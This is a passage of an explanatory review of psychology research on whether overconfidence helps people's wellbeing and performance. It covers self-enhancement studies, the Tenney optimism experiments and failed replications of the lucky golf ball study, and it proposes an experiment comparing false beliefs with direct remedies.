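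Dufner and colleagues infer from the 25 studies that checked self-ratings against an outside measure that overrating, not real ability, explains the link. These studies make ability a less likely explanation, but they used the kind of scores that Humberg and colleagues criticise. With such scores, the benefit of a high self-view can look like the benefit of an inflated one. Dufner worked on both projects, and their results are compatible. People who think well of themselves tend to be somewhat happier, but it is unclear whether overrating themselves adds to that happiness.

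The review also helps explain why some researchers found that overrating oneself was harmful. In three studies with 437 people, the correlation between overrating oneself and adjustment was −0.17. These studies subtracted observers' ratings of a person from her own ratings, and used observers' ratings again to measure her adjustment. Observers who like someone tend to rate her as both able and well adjusted, so the subtraction produces a negative correlation even if overrating does no harm. Zuckerman and Knee had raised this problem in 1996 in a comment on work by Colvin, Block and the psychologist David Funder.

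In ten studies that followed a total of 1,432 people over time, those who overrated themselves more were better adjusted later, even after allowing for how well adjusted they had been at the start (a standardised coefficient of 0.14). This makes it less likely that the link exists only because happier people overrate themselves, but something else, such as a supportive family, could raise both self-views and later happiness. Taylor and Brown had also suggested that illusions are especially useful to people under threat, but the review found about the same correlation for people facing adversity as for everyone else.

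Other people's reactions were less consistent. People who overrated their competence and drive seemed more capable but less warm. Those who overrated themselves in general made a better impression on strangers, but not on people who knew them well. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which confidence helped people in interviews lasting only a few seconds, and suggests that the benefit may not last once colleagues get to know the person.

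### How much optimism helps, and how much people expect it to

To find out whether confidence improves performance, researchers have to change people's confidence at random. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, did this and asked other people to predict the results. Their earlier experiments had shown that people recommend more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making one, much as CFAR advises people to weigh the odds first and then get on with the work.

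In one experiment, 102 people guessed the ages of strangers in photographs. After a practice round, the researchers told a randomly chosen half that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and told the others 30%. Another 48 people learned about this procedure and predicted how each group would do. Later experiments used maths problems and *Where's Waldo?* pictures, in which people search a crowded scene for one character.

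| Task | Score with high expectations | Score with low expectations | Actual difference (points) | Predicted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Maths, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Maths, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 0.4 | 28.9 |
| Maths, online, with each predictor judging only one of the two groups | 38.4% | 45.0% | −6.6 | 14.6 |
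| Finding Waldo | 46.4% | 44.1% | 2.3 | 17.2 |

High expectations did not significantly improve the score on any task. The less optimistic group did significantly better in one case, but it seems to have been better at maths from the start, and the difference was no longer significant once Tenney and colleagues adjusted for practice test scores. Overestimating how much the feedback would change people's hopes does not fully explain the predictors' error, because 60 new predictors who learned exactly how optimistic the two age-guessing groups had been still expected a difference of 14 points.

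The low expectations in these experiments were close to accurate. In the age-guessing test, people told to expect a score of 70% predicted 66% and got 43%, while those told to expect 30% predicted 44% and got 39%. The first two maths tests had a similar pattern. The experiments therefore come close to comparing an inflated belief with an accurate one, and the inflated belief brought no clear benefit.

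The age-guessing test and the first maths test don't rule out a small benefit. Their results are compatible with a true gain of up to 7 to 9 points, though not with the 12 or 14 that people predicted. The tests were also short and unimportant to the participants. Someone about to play in a final, or a founder in her second bad year, might gain more from confidence.

### The lucky golf ball

Many people took a 2010 experiment at the University of Cologne as evidence that false confidence can directly improve skill. The researchers gave 28 students a golf ball and told some of them that it had been lucky so far. Those students sank 65% of their putts, compared with 48% for students who were told only that everyone had used the ball.

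Calin-Jageman and Caldwell (2014), in *Replication of the Superstition and Performance Study*, repeated the experiment with 124 students in the United States. They used the same words but moved the target further away because their students found the original distance too easy. The group with the lucky ball did only 2% better, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second attempt, with 111 people, they used balls with a green clover on them and told people, "Wow! You get to use the lucky ball". This made people feel luckier but again had almost no effect on their putting.

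Across both attempts, the effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The original golf experiment had reported 0.83. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell also combined all the studies they discussed and got an average effect of 0.40, but the studies with the strongest designs showed no effect. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell asked participants how lucky they had felt, not how well they had expected to putt, so feeling lucky may not have raised confidence much. Still, the simplest explanation is that the original result was due to chance in a small sample.

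More recent work on movement skills supports the same conclusion. Murphy, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, repeated a different golf experiment, in which people reportedly putted better when they had reason to expect success. FORRT's *Enhanced expectancies facilitate golf putting*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the attempt as a failure, with an effect incompatible with the original. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs has substantially exaggerated*, reviewed research on learning such skills and concluded that small studies and selective publication had made the benefits of raised expectations look much larger than they were.

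### Effort or complacency

Golfers in these experiments all took ten putts, so confidence could help only by making them putt better. On many real tasks, confidence could also change how long people keep trying. In the Waldo experiment, people with high expectations searched for an average of 15.0 minutes, compared with 12.4 for people with low expectations. Tenney and colleagues describe a 1990 study of 64 undergraduates with a similar result. Students who were led to feel more capable attempted more word problems but didn't get more of them right.

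Extra persistence is useful only if it achieves enough to justify the time. The more optimistic searchers spent about a fifth longer and found 5.6 characters instead of 5.3, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, they found one more character for every nine minutes of extra searching, while the less optimistic group found one every two and a half minutes. Taylor and Brown recognised that people may persist at impossible tasks, but thought the evidence was unclear because in some studies people with high self-esteem were more likely to stop when they had the chance.

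Confidence could also make people lazy. Dufner and colleagues mention the worry that people who already rate their performance highly see little reason to improve. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts this for tasks where able people can succeed with little effort. The Waldo experiment can't test that prediction, because there was always another character to find.

### What this implies for direct change

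When confidence had an effect in these experiments, it was mostly on persistence, which people can change without a false belief. The more optimistic searchers spent an average of 75 seconds on each picture, and the others spent 62. A person could simply decide to search each picture for 13 seconds longer. She could also go back to shorter searches if she noticed she was finding little in the extra time, while someone who overrated her skill might not see a reason to.

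The evidence about wellbeing is more favourable to false beliefs than the evidence about performance. If a high self-view causes happiness, a founder can't get the same happiness by changing her decision rule. Becoming more able might work, because her high opinion of herself could then be accurate. That takes time, and some people will never be good at what they most want to be good at. They might care less about it, which is a change of goals, or take pride in something they do well.

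This evidence does not show that a rule, a goal or real improvement works as well as an illusion. Tenney and colleagues compared high expectations with low ones, and Calin-Jageman and Caldwell compared a lucky ball with an ordinary one. To test whether direct change works as well as a false belief, researchers would have to give some people an accurate belief along with a rule, a goal or other help.

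### An experiment that would compare them

Researchers could ask volunteers to search for hidden figures in pictures, in six sessions over three weeks. Volunteers would earn money for each figure they found, but could switch at any time to a dull task that paid by the minute, so those who kept searching would give up that pay. The researchers would first use a long practice session to estimate how likely each volunteer was to find a figure within a given time, then randomly assign the volunteers to five groups.

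| Group | What people learn about their chances | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | The best available estimate | None |
| False belief | An estimate 20 points too high | None |
| Lower threshold | The best available estimate | A rule to keep searching at lower odds than they normally would |
| Stronger incentive | The best available estimate | A bonus for each figure found |
| Plan | The best available estimate | An if-then plan for the moment they want to give up |

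A pilot study would set the rule and the bonus so that people in those groups searched about as long as people with the false belief. Otherwise, the experiment might compare a strong version of one remedy with a weak version of another. The researchers would pay participants for accurate predictions, to check that the false estimate had changed what they expected. They would record how long people searched, how many figures they found, and how much they earned, minus the bonus and what they could have made from the dull task. They would also ask about mood and anxiety in every session, since encouragement might wear off as results came in.

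Before the last session, everyone would choose between a fixed fee and payment for each figure found. This choice has the same purpose as the potted plants in Pinker's thermometer example. People who overrate their chances would probably reject fees higher than they could expect to earn per figure found, and the experiment would measure how much money they lose by doing so.

The result would favour direct change if at least one of the three groups with extra help matched the false-belief group in earnings and mood and made better choices about the fee. It would favour false belief if the false-belief group earned more or felt better than all the others, by more than it lost through bad choices. If that group only felt better, the false belief would be useful for comfort but not for performance. If it did no better than the group with accurate beliefs and no help, the false belief would have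 shown no benefit for direct change to replace.

Researchers need large samples to conclude that two groups did equally well, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. They would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations if the groups did not really differ, and the Waldo experiment had about 155 in each.

Two additions would address questions the earlier studies left open. A sixth group could train until its real success rate matched the rate the false-belief group was told it had. Both groups would then think equally well of themselves, but only the trained group would be right, so any difference in mood would help to separate the effect of a high self-view from that of an inflated one. The researchers could also run a version with a single prize for finding a small number of figures. If false confidence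 makes people complacent, the false-belief group should practise less in that version and miss the prize more often.
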